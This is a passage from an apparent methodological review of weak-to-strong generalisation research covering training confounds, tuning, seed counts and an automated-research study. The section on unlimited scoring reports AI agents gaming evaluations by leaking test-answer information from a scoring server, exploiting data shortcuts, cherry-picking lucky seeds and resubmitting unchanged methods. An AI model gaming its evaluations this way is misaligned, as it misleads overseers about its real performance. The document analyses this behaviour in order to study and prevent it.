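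Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on weak labels and trained a new final layer on true labels. The resulting model reached 78% accuracy, noticeably better than the student trained only on weak labels. Training on weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the model's internal activations, even though the student still gave many wrong ones. The experiment uses true labels, so it isn't a valid training method, but it suggests that a better final layer might recover some of the student's lost accuracy.

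### Generative fine-tuning

For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues added an unsupervised training step they call generative fine-tuning. The large model learned to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate replies, without using data on which reply people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points against the matched ceiling.

Since the training text included the replies that people ranked worst, it shouldn't directly reveal their preferences. But some replies came from people or from stronger models, so the student may have learned from better writing than its supervisor could produce. The naive student also had less training overall. Making up the difference with unrelated text would show whether the gain depends on text from the task.

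### Filtering changes the number of updates

A filter is meant to remove wrong labels before the student trains on them. With a fixed number of epochs, it also reduces the number of updates. With 10,000 weak labels, two epochs and a batch size of 32, the student gets 625 updates. If the filter keeps half of the labels, it gets about 312. Stopping earlier can raise PGR on its own, so a higher PGR after filtering doesn't prove that the filter chose good labels.

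| Run | Labels | Epochs | Updates | Times the student sees each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 10,000 | 2 | 625 | 2 |
| Filtered half | 5,000 | 2 | 312 | 2 |
| Random half | 5,000 | 2 | 312 | 2 |
| All labels, shorter run | 10,000 | 1 | 312 | 1 |
| Filtered half, longer run | 5,000 | 4 | 625 | 4 |

The random half is the best control because it matches the filtered half in everything except which labels remain. Extending the filtered run to four epochs also restores the 625 updates, but it gives the student more chances to memorise each label.

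Training on a random half of the weak labels could even work better than training on all of them. In the linear-regression model of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a student trained on too many weak labels fits the noise in its teacher's labels, so removing labels at random can make a student that did worse than its teacher do better. This result may not carry over to language models, but it shows why a filter needs to be compared with a random subset of the same size.

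Filtering also shortens training, which can make a filter look worse than it is. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. With 10,000 labels before filtering and the usual two epochs, the student would get only 31 to 125 updates, so too little training could explain some of the disappointing results.

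### Newer filtering and two-stage methods

Like Lang and colleagues' selective method, several others from 2025 and 2026 select weak labels, replace them or train the student in stages:

- *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* describes a method that keeps questions on which the supervisor answers consistently, then uses the resulting student to label the discarded ones.
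- Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, train the student on all the weak labels and then again on a selected subset.
- Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each weak label is correct.
- Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *EnsemW2S*, combine several supervisors, each of which concentrates on the mistakes of the earlier ones.

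Their comparisons with a simpler baseline differ in how well they match training and tuning:

| Method | Did the baseline have equal updates? | Did it have equal tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | Equal epochs, but the method has an extra loss on true labels from another dataset | Not shown |
| *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* | No, it had more than the filtered student | No, only the method had a search over thresholds |
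| Zhou and colleagues | No, it had no second stage | Not shown |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Yes, the same number of examples and the same recipe | Not shown |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear |

Unequal training doesn't make a result worthless, and some of these papers include other experiments that help to separate the causes.

#### Fewer updates

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, the supervisor answers each mathematics question ten times. The filter keeps a question if the most common answer appears often enough. Every student trains for two epochs with a batch size of 128, so a student trained on the full set of 7,000 school-level questions from GSM8K gets about 109 updates. If the filter kept 60% of the questions, the student would get about 66 updates.

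With Llama 3 70B as the student, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.2% to 80.3% after filtering, and to 81.5% after the second stage. The corresponding PGRs were 0.07, 0.99 and 1.21. These figures imply a gap of only about 5.6 points between supervisor and ceiling, so a gain of about 5 points looks like almost complete recovery.

The search over thresholds explains little of the first-stage gain. The researchers tried thresholds from 50% to 80%, and even the worst gave an accuracy of 79.0%. The smaller number of updates is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the main comparison doesn't include a student trained on a random subset of the same size.

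The evidence for the second stage is better. When the researchers added the student's new answers without filtering them, the student had more examples and so more updates, but its accuracy stayed the same or fell at all four thresholds. When they filtered the answers, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.9 points at every threshold. More training alone therefore doesn't explain the second-stage gain.

#### More updates

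Zhou and colleagues used Qwen1.5 models and eight datasets covering skills such as mathematics, planning and commonsense reasoning. With the smallest supervisor, their student had a PGR of about 0.5, compared with about 0.3 for the ordinary student.

The second stage gives the student more training than the baseline. Suppose there are 10,000 weak labels and each stage lasts two epochs at the paper's batch size of 40. The first stage takes 500 updates. If the filter keeps 70% of the labels, the second stage adds 350, an increase of 70%.

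The researchers found that skipping the first stage made the student worse, which they attribute to the broader range of data in that stage. But in this example, skipping it also removes more than half of the updates. Running the second stage on a random 70% of the labels would show what the selection contributes while keeping the amount of training the same.

Training through intermediate models raises a similar problem. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues improved PGR by having each model label data for a slightly larger one, a method they call bootstrapping. They used 50,000 new puzzles at each step. The final student had as many updates as a naive student, but the whole chain needed three times as many weakly labelled puzzles.

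#### Extra true labels

Lang and colleagues train their classifier, which predicts whether the student knows an answer, together with the student, using true labels from ARC, a set of science questions. This extra training could improve the student even if the classifier never selected any labels. Their own experiments with Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor show that it does:

| Dataset | Naive PGR | With the ARC training but no selection | Full method |
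|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The ARC training alone produced about three-quarters of the improvement on SciQ, two-thirds on BoolQ and a little over a third on CosmosQA. The rest of the method still helped on all three datasets, but a comparison with naive fine-tuning greatly overstates the benefit of choosing labels selectively.

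Agrawal and colleagues train their student on easy examples with true labels as well as hard examples with weak labels. They also ran separate experiments without the easy examples, which are a fairer comparison with ordinary weak-to-strong training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also need true labels to train the network that judges weak labels, though these can come from a different dataset of the same kind.

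#### Easier examples

A filter may leave the student with easier questions as well as more accurate labels. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, stricter thresholds reduced the average difficulty of competition mathematics questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale. As filtering became stricter, the student first improved and then got worse.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty separately. They trained students on equal numbers of chess puzzles, with Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, and measured accuracy:

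| Student | Random puzzles, weak labels | Random puzzles of matched difficulty, weak labels | Selected puzzles, weak labels | Selected puzzles, true labels | Random puzzles, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% | 35.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 32.7% | 38.0% | 36.2% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% | 43.6% | 39.9% |

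Easier puzzles account for most of the smallest student's gain. For the two largest students, puzzles of matched difficulty gave worse results than random ones, so the benefit must come from something else, such as more accurate labels. About 95% of the selected labels were correct.

The choice of training puzzles also affects the ceiling. The 14B model scored 43.6% when trained with true labels on the selected puzzles and 39.9% when trained with true labels on random ones. The supervisor scored 6.9%. The student trained on selected weak labels therefore has a PGR of 1.13 against the random ceiling and 1.01 against the selected one, so most of the student's apparent lead over true labels came from training on different puzzles.

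## Tuning effort, random seeds and choosing the best run

Researchers usually try many versions of a new training method before publishing it. They adjust the loss, the thresholds and the learning rate, fix whatever goes wrong and report the version that works. They often take the naive baseline's settings from an earlier paper or the defaults in someone else's code. The new method can then have a higher PGR just because they searched harder for a good run of it.

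### Tuning one method more than the other

A search can raise a score by finding better settings or by finding a lucky run. Rerunning the winning settings with new random seeds removes the luck but keeps the benefit of the better settings. That benefit may have little to do with the method, since the baseline might gain just as much from its own search.

Suppose a new method is on average no better than the baseline, and researchers try 20 settings for it. The true PGRs of these settings have a standard deviation of 0.1, and chance adds noise of the same size to each run. If both are normally distributed, the best of the 20 measured scores will be about 0.26 above the average. If the researchers rerun that setting, its score should still be about 0.13 above the average, half the original lead. A baseline run with one typical setting would therefore score about 0.13 lower, but giving the baseline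 the same search would close that gap on average.

Some methods also have more settings to tune. The confidence loss adds a final value of α, a warm-up period and a threshold rule to the settings of naive fine-tuning. More settings mean more chances to find a combination that works well, or one that scores well by luck.

Uneven tuning can also make a good method look worse than it is. Burns and colleagues tried two simpler losses that push the student's probabilities away from 50%. These helped in early experiments with linear probes, but in full fine-tuning they generally did worse than the confidence loss. The researchers had not tuned every method optimally, so the ranking may partly reflect how much tuning each loss received.

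### Choosing settings with true labels

Researchers normally choose settings by comparing accuracy on ground-truth labels. In a weak-to-strong experiment, this is invalid for the same reason as ground-truth early stopping, and it is harder for readers to notice. Choosing settings by agreement with the weak labels is allowed, but it has the same drawback as weak-label early stopping.

The older field of weakly supervised learning has the same problem. Many of its methods need a substantial number of correctly labelled examples for early stopping or tuning. Anyone who has such examples could also train on them directly, so a method that needs them should at least beat direct training.

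A reasonable compromise is to tune on tasks with known answers and test on tasks not used for tuning. Burns and colleagues did roughly this, tuning their methods only on smaller models and 8 of the 22 language datasets, and holding out the full GPT-4 model and the other datasets.

The result for the confidence loss is more convincing because the largest improvement came with the largest student, which the researchers had not used for tuning. They had also seen positive results with linear probes, which they trained with a very different recipe, so the loss doesn't seem to depend on one lucky combination of settings.

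The safeguard has some gaps, though. Burns and colleagues say they checked students against the true labels many times while developing their methods. They describe "about half" of the language tasks as held out throughout the project, which is fewer than the 14 they didn't tune on, so they may have looked at results on a few of those 14. The headline median also covers all 22 datasets, including the 8 used for tuning. The paper plots each dataset separately, so readers can compare the two groups, but a median for the held-out datasets alone would have been a cleaner test.

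Burns and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the higher value of α for the largest students. They could have tuned it on models smaller than the full GPT-4, if "largest" includes any.

Picking a different method for each task is another form of selection. The opening graph in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" shows the best method in each setting: the confidence loss for language tasks, bootstrapping for chess and generative fine-tuning for reward modelling. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling. The graph fairly shows what is possible, but someone with a new task and no true labels wouldn't know which of the three methods to use, and would probably do worse on average.

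### How many seeds a comparison needs

Two runs with identical settings can give different scores because of their random seeds. Suppose the supervisor and ceiling are 10 accuracy points apart, and the student's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds. Dividing by the gap gives a standard deviation of 0.1 in PGR. One point is not a pessimistic assumption, since the standard deviation ranged from 1.2 to 4.0 points in the handwritten-digit experiment by Oh and colleagues, although their networks were much smaller than language models.

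The calculations below assume that:

- the weak labels, the ceiling and the test set stay fixed
- scores are normally distributed and independent from seed to seed
- both methods vary by the same amount

If researchers run one method with several seeds and report only the best, they can expect this much improvement from chance alone:

| Equal runs tried | Expected lead of the best run over the average |
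|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.25 |

Comparing the best of 10 runs with a single baseline run therefore makes the method look about 0.15 better than it is. If both methods report their best of 10, the bias cancels out on average only when they are equally variable; otherwise it favours the less stable method. The best of 10 runs from a method with a standard deviation of 0.2 would be expected to exceed that method's average by 0.31, so it would beat the best run from an equally good but steadier method by about 0.15.

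Averages are better, but they need more runs than most people would guess. Suppose the true difference between two methods is 0.05, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of seeds for each method is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 0.1^2}{0.05^2} \approx 63$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of PGR and $\delta$ is the true difference. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. Establishing a difference of half an accuracy point would take 126 students in total.

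The number of seeds needed falls quickly for larger effects, and five or six per method are enough to detect a difference of 0.2 in PGR. The number rises just as quickly when the gap between supervisor and ceiling narrows. With a gap of 5 points, the same 1-point noise becomes 0.2 in PGR, and detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 250 seeds per method.

There are ways to get the same precision with fewer seeds per dataset. If each seed gives both methods the same example order and starting weights, some of the noise may affect them equally. With a correlation of 0.5 between the paired scores, about 32 pairs would be enough instead of 63. Using many datasets also helps. With 22 datasets, each with a 10-point gap, 3 seeds per method on each dataset would be enough to detect an average difference of 0.05 across those datasets. This wouldn't show which individual datasets had improved, or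 whether the average would hold on new ones.

Consistent with this arithmetic, Burns and colleagues write in the notes to the released OpenAI code that it gives results qualitatively similar to the paper's with multiple seeds and a large gap in model size. But one of their example commands pairs neighbouring models, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, with one seed and 100 test examples. At 80% accuracy, the standard error from 100 examples is 4 points, or 0.4 in PGR if the accuracy gap is 10 points. The command is useful for checking that the program runs, but a PGR calculated from it would mean very little.

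### Anthropic's search with automated researchers

In the largest published search for a higher PGR, a 2026 Anthropic study by Wen and colleagues, AI agents reached 0.97 and human researchers reached 0.23. The study used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Wen and colleagues chose these models because the performance gap between them was large, the supervisor was better than chance on every task, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

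All three tasks were yes-or-no judgements. Each had one test set similar to the training data and another that differed from it:

| Task | Training data and similar test set | Different test set |
|---|---|---|
| Which chat reply people prefer | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Whether a mathematics answer is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Whether a program is correct | Easier TACO problems | Harder TACO problems |

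Two of the authors tuned four existing methods on the chat task: ordinary training on weak labels, training only on the confident weak labels, a method that uses the student's own untrained judgements, and a method that trains the student to write critiques for the supervisor.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days. Each had a separate workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared findings and code. The search took 800 cumulative hours and cost about $18,000.

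The agents had a much larger search budget than the humans. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, though the humans' training jobs could have run overnight. The agents could also invent new methods, while the humans tuned four existing ones. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore describe the result as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison".

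With the same models and tools, the agents' scores also differed greatly depending on how the researchers organised the search. Anthropic reports that nine agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, which means a PGR below 0.7. The human score might also have changed a lot with more time or different starting points.

Wen and colleagues don't give the baselines' learning rates, training lengths or numbers of seeds, so readers can't tell from the published account how well tuned the baselines were. They have released the code, data and baselines, so other researchers can rerun them, but no independent replication appears to have been published.

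### Unlimited scoring and lucky seeds

The agents could not see the test labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and get back a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set". The resulting scores measure how well the search did on that test set and are likely to overestimate performance on new data.

In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, picked the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. This is worse than reporting one lucky run because it lets information from the true labels into training. Some seeds produce models that really are more accurate, and only the true labels show which ones. The next student learns from the chosen model, so its training no longer depends on weak supervision alone.

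Agents also found shortcuts in the data. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could ignore the supervisor and choose that answer. In coding, agents grouped programs by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. They also ran the programs against their own tests. Some agents found ways to get information about the correct test answers from the scoring system.

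The shortcuts also worked on the second test sets for mathematics and coding, so testing on different data did not expose them. Wen and colleagues had already tried to remove such patterns, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level, but they did not predict what the agents would find. They therefore ran the main search only on chat preferences, which were harder to exploit.

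Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts like these, and that the shortcuts don't invalidate the results. But its examples come from mathematics and coding, and it doesn't say whether repeated seed selection contributed to the 0.97 result on chat. Wen and colleagues don't report how the winning method scored when rerun with new seeds.

Luck from a single round of selection can't explain most of the improvement. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 1,000 equally good runs would be expected to beat the average by only 0.32, but the agents beat the human baseline by 0.74. Selection over several generations could add more luck, but the strong transfer to mathematics, described below, also suggests that the agents found something useful.

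Wen and colleagues checked whether the methods became more complex during the search, because growing complexity could be a sign of overfitting to one dataset. Complexity rose at first and then stayed almost level while PGR kept increasing. This is mildly reassuring about the methods, but it doesn't rule out seed selection, since choosing a luckier seed doesn't make a method more complex.

Agents in other projects have also tried to benefit from noise in their scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by agents to train safer models. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

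The research group Arcadia Impact describes similar behaviour in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. One agent decided that its score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row. In another task, where a language model graded blog posts, all the agents eventually resubmitted the same text. In a comment on the post, a reader describes an agent whose last 13 submissions differed mainly in their random seeds, even though the real goal, according to its instructions, was to do well on a separate hidden test set.

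Limiting the number of submissions may not help much. Wen and colleagues found that a limit suppressed these tactics only when it was very strict, around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

Keeping the final test out of the search protects better. Chen and colleagues had their agents compete on one set of benchmarks, used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and then tested the chosen method with a separate behavioural audit. They also warn that the best score among roughly 150 methods is biased upwards. If all 150 were equally good, the best score would still be expected to be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by chance.

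*Automating ML for Science* (2026) has a stricter rule for agents that search for better scientific models. The test data are not on the agent's machine, and a human operator runs the final test after the search ends. If there is no validation set, the agent must decide in advance how it will choose a model, for instance by training for a fixed number of epochs.

Choosing the best run on a validation set is harder with weak supervision, because true labels in that set would bring back the information that the experiment is meant to exclude. Training for a fixed number of epochs avoids this problem. So does using a selection rule chosen on other tasks, as Burns and colleagues did.

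### A curriculum that changes the whole recipe

One of the agents' methods consists almost entirely of changes to the training recipe. It has a PGR of 0.68 and works in two phases:

1. The student trains for two epochs on the half of the examples whose weak labels are most confident.
2. The same student trains for three more epochs on all the examples, at half the learning rate.

The agent reasoned that confident labels are less noisy. The student learns the reliable patterns first, and the smaller updates in the second phase help preserve them when it trains on the less reliable labels.

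The curriculum also changes the amount of training. In this table, one pass at the full learning rate counts as 1, ignoring any decay within a phase:

| Examples | Passes at full rate | Passes at half rate | Total passes | Total learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident half | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Other half | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Average | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |

The less confident labels get 43% of the total learning rate of the confident ones. The method therefore works partly like a loss that gives uncertain labels less weight, and the order of the two phases might add little. The benefit could also come from the longer training or the lower final rate. Running the first phase on a random half of the examples would show how much the choice of confident labels contributes. Keeping the full learning rate in the second phase would isolate the effect of halving it.

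One of the four tuned human baselines also trained on confident weak labels, and none of the four scored above 0.23, so confident labels alone don't seem to explain a PGR of 0.68. The remaining 0.45 could come from the second phase, the number of epochs, the learning rate or the repeated scoring that led to this version. Wen and colleagues say that the agents usually ran extensive ablations, removing one component at a time to see what it contributed. But the paper doesn't include a breakdown for the curriculum, and the agents had the same test score to guide them.

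One of the agents' best-scoring methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trains 16 students with different seeds and combines their predictions after dropping the most extreme 15% at each end. This use of seeds is legitimate because it needs no true labels. The method also shows each student every pair of chat replies in both orders and averages the two predictions, which largely cancels out any preference for whichever reply comes first. Both steps could also help naive students, so the fair comparison is with 16 naive students combined in the same way, which Wen and colleagues don't report.

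When an idea failed, the agents could also read the training logs, change the settings and try again. This is good research practice, but it meant that the agents kept working on new ideas while the baselines stayed as the two humans had left them after a week.

The study shows that searching over methods and recipes together can greatly raise PGR on one dataset. We still don't know what PGR naive fine-tuning would reach if 800 hours were spent tuning only its epochs, learning rate and stopping rule. That experiment would be better evidence of how much the training recipe matters than any of the agents' winning methods.

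### Transfer to new tasks and a larger model

Wen and colleagues took two ideas from the chat task and applied them to mathematics and coding. They allowed new hyperparameter settings but no changes to the methods themselves:

| Idea | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second idea | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

The best idea worked on both new datasets, and its coding score was still double the human baseline. The second idea relied heavily on the judgements the student made before fine-tuning, which were much weaker on coding than on mathematics.

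This is the best evidence in the study that the gains were not just luck on one test set. It is less informative about training recipes, because the researchers retuned the settings for each dataset and don't say which labels they used. Mathematics and coding were also the two tasks with known shortcuts. A method developed on chat wouldn't have been designed to exploit those shortcuts, but a student model could still learn them during training. Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several datasets at once and then testing on new ones.

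The production trial on Claude Sonnet 4 used a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Even 0.5 may be slightly too high, because it is the best result among the configurations tried.

Anthropic calls the idea in this trial the agents' "most effective method". Wen and colleagues identify it as a label-correction method that had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, where the top score was 0.97. If their description is right, the top-scoring method has not had a production trial.

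The label-correction method estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines this estimate with the large model's preference before fine-tuning. Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time on similar examples. If the large model assigns reply B a probability of 90%, the odds for A are 0.7 × 0.1 to 0.3 × 0.9, which is a probability of about 21%, and the method changes the label to B. If the large model assigns B only 52%, the probability of A is 68%, and the label hardly changes. The student then trains on the corrected labels, and the method repeats the correction with the student's new predictions.

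Wen and colleagues think the production trial failed because the large model's preferences were too close to 50% to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, since they only asked the model to answer A or B immediately. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences. This is plausible, because the method depends on the model having clear preferences. The failure also fits their broader observation that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models on which they were found. A second trial that let the model reason first would help to show whether the problem was how they asked the question or a method that only suits the original setup.

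## Tests that separate real generalisation from training artefacts

The first test is to give the baseline the same recipe, tuning effort and selection rule as the new method. If the gain in PGR disappears, it was an artefact. A gain that remains probably comes from the method, but the student may still not have overcome its supervisor's mistakes. It may have been able to answer correctly before training, or it may only have averaged out random noise in the labels. Further tests can check for both.

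### The matched grid

Suppose researchers report that a new method raised PGR from 0.30 to 0.55, but they also trained the new students for longer and with a different learning-rate schedule. They have run only two of the four combinations of method and recipe. Running the other two might give this grid (the numbers are invented):

| | Old recipe | New recipe | Effect of the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
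| Baseline | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| New method | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.20 |
| Effect of the method | +0.05 | +0.05 | |

The recipe accounts for 0.20 of the reported 0.25 gain, and the method for only 0.05. All four cells need the same weak labels and ceiling, and the two students in each column need the same number of updates.

The effects don't always add up so neatly. Any of these grids would produce the same headline:

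| | Baseline, old recipe | Method, old recipe | Baseline, new recipe | Method, new recipe | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Each change needs the other | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| The changes overlap | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.20 |

The interaction is the method's effect under the new recipe minus its effect under the old one. In the second row, neither change has any effect alone, so the gain from the two together can't sensibly be divided between them. In the third row, the method adds 0.20 under the old recipe and nothing under the new one. This can happen when both changes fix the same problem, as the confidence loss and better early stopping probably do to some extent.

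A full grid can estimate a method's effect with about as many students as an ordinary comparison. By the earlier calculation, detecting a difference of 0.05 between two methods takes 126 students. In a grid, researchers can average the method's effect over both recipes, so about 32 seeds in each of the four cells give the same precision. But the average is only informative if the interaction is small. Detecting an interaction of 0.05 would take about 500 students, so most experiments can only detect large ones.

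### A separate learning rate for each method

Using the same learning rate for both methods can favour either of them, because different losses produce gradients of different sizes. Suppose a student gives "correct" a probability of 90% and the weak label is 20%. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the student's logit is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Under the confidence loss with α at 0.75, the mixed target is 80%, so the gradient is only 0.10. A learning rate that makes a naive student copy mistakes quickly may do no harm with the confidence loss.

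In this invented example, the result depends on which rate the researchers happen to choose:

| Learning rate | PGR, baseline | PGR, new method | Apparent effect of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.44 | 0.55 | +0.11 |
| $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.31 | 0.47 | +0.16 |
| Best rate for each | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, provided both methods get the same number of attempts. But the baseline did best at the lowest rate tested, so the researchers should try a lower one before trusting the 0.05. They also need to choose the rates on separate tuning tasks and run the final comparison with new seeds.

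### What the large model could do before training

PGR leaves out how well the large model could already do the task. Zero-shot prompting measures this by describing the task to the untrained model and asking for an answer. Few-shot prompting also puts a few solved examples in the prompt.

Burns and colleagues compared both with fine-tuning on seven of their language tasks. In the prompt for science questions, for instance, they told the model that a question and an answer would follow, and asked it for a 1 if the answer was correct and a 0 otherwise. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes but improved greatly for the larger ones. On many tasks, prompting the largest models with five examples with true labels was competitive with fine-tuning them on true labels.

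They then had the weak supervisor label the five examples. This is a severe test, because a supervisor with 70% accuracy has only a 17% chance of getting all five right. Students performed worse than with true labels, but improved with better supervisors. Small students also did worse than when fine-tuned on weak labels, but for the largest students, using five weakly labelled examples matched or beat naive fine-tuning on the whole weakly labelled dataset. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss was still generally better than either method.

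Some chess students did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. The pretraining data help explain this. They included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher, written in the same notation as the puzzles, so the models were already fairly good at the puzzles before fine-tuning.

Computing PGR for the large model before it is trained on weak labels shows how much that training added. Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the large model 74% zero-shot, the student 76% and the ceiling 82%. The student's PGR is 0.50, but the large model's zero-shot PGR is already 0.33. Training on weak labels therefore added 2 points of the student's 6-point lead over the supervisor.

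A high zero-shot score has two reasonable interpretations. Burns and colleagues want the supervisor to bring out what the large model already knows and do not expect it to teach new skills. On this view, a high score is encouraging because it means the knowledge is there and easy to reach. But if a one-sentence prompt reaches most of it, little of the gain can be credited to the weak labels, and the experiment is poor evidence about tasks where nobody can elicit the knowledge with a prompt. A method meant to make weak labels more useful should beat the prompt as well as the supervisor.

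Prompting does not explain every gain. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports averages over 180 training runs, which paired supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks:

| Model | Average accuracy | PGR, calculated from the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Large model before training | 75.1% | −0.58 |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | 0 |
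| Student | 82.5% | 0.46 |
| Ceiling | 86.3% | 1 |

Here the large model started worse than its supervisor, so training on weak labels made a real difference. These students are much smaller than the largest GPT-4 models, which fits the finding that prompting becomes competitive only at large sizes.

A bad prompt can lower a model's score before training and so exaggerate the gain from training. Researchers should therefore try several prompts on their tuning tasks. They should also calculate ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off.

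### Pretraining leakage

The large model may do well partly because it read about the task during pretraining, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. They think it highly likely, for example, that simple science questions like those in SciQ appear in some form in GPT-4's pretraining data. That data also contains a great deal of human-level work, while a future model with superhuman abilities might never have seen those abilities demonstrated. Its knowledge could then be harder to bring out, and today's PGR scores would overstate the gains to expect from such a model.

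A comparison between two training methods can still be fair despite leakage, because both students start from the same pretrained model. But leakage limits what a high PGR implies about new tasks. It may also distort comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more, though they did not test this.

The image experiment with DINO models is the best evidence that the effect does not depend on leakage alone, because those models saw no class labels in pretraining and nobody can prompt them for a class. For language models, a practical check is to write test questions after the pretraining cutoff, using facts the data can't contain or new combinations of familiar ideas.

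Another test varies the amount of pretraining and keeps the fine-tuning recipe fixed. Yao and colleagues did this with hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, and success appeared in a fairly distinct transition as pretraining progressed. Success also correlated with how well the model represented concepts as directions in its internal activations. This is strong evidence that the gain depends on what the student learned in pretraining, but it can't separate general ability from leakage, because a later checkpoint has more of both.

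### Same-size supervisors and random errors

Even a student with no advantage over its supervisor can sometimes surpass it. A supervisor trained on few examples makes some mistakes that depend on which examples it saw. A fresh copy of the same model, trained on many of the supervisor's labels, may reduce these mistakes. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* mentions earlier work in which students outperformed teachers that were just as powerful.

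One test replaces the small supervisor with a copy of the student's own pretrained model, trained on so few true labels that it is only as accurate as the small supervisor. This copy then labels the training data for a second copy. Researchers should report the result in accuracy points, because performance gap recovered (PGR) is unreliable when a properly trained supervisor and the ceiling are the same model.

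A second control replaces the supervisor's mistakes with random ones at the same rate. For hard labels, researchers start with the true labels and flip some at random. For soft labels, they can shuffle the supervisor's probabilities among examples with the same true answer. This preserves label accuracy and confidence levels but removes any connection between the mistakes and the content of the questions.

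The results might look like this (again with invented numbers):

| Source of the labels | Label accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small supervisor | 70% | 76% |
| Same-size supervisor with little training | 70% | 74% |
| True labels with random errors | 70% | 81% |
| True labels | 100% | 82% |

The student gained 4 points from a supervisor of its own size, so much of the original 6-point gain may have nothing to do with a strong model learning from a weaker one. Random errors lowered its score by only 1 point. The patterns in the small supervisor's mistakes account for the difference between 76% and 81%. If the first and third students had both reached 81%, the supervisor's mistakes would have behaved like noise, and the experiment would provide little evidence about overcoming systematic errors.

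Burns and colleagues varied the kind of error while keeping the error rate fixed. They put the wrong labels on random examples, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the examples where the ceiling model was least confident, or those it got right most confidently. PGR varied enormously between these sets, so a method that works with one kind of mistake may fail with another. The researchers warn against choosing an error type just because it gives good results. Random errors, for example, are easy to overcome but a poor model of human mistakes.

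One of their smaller experiments shows how noise can inflate a gain. They took a linear supervisor that the student could imitate perfectly and flipped some of its labels at random. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips. For example, if the supervisor had been 80% accurate and the flips had reduced its labels to 65%, a student at 80% would have beaten those labels by 15 points without correcting any of the supervisor's systematic errors.

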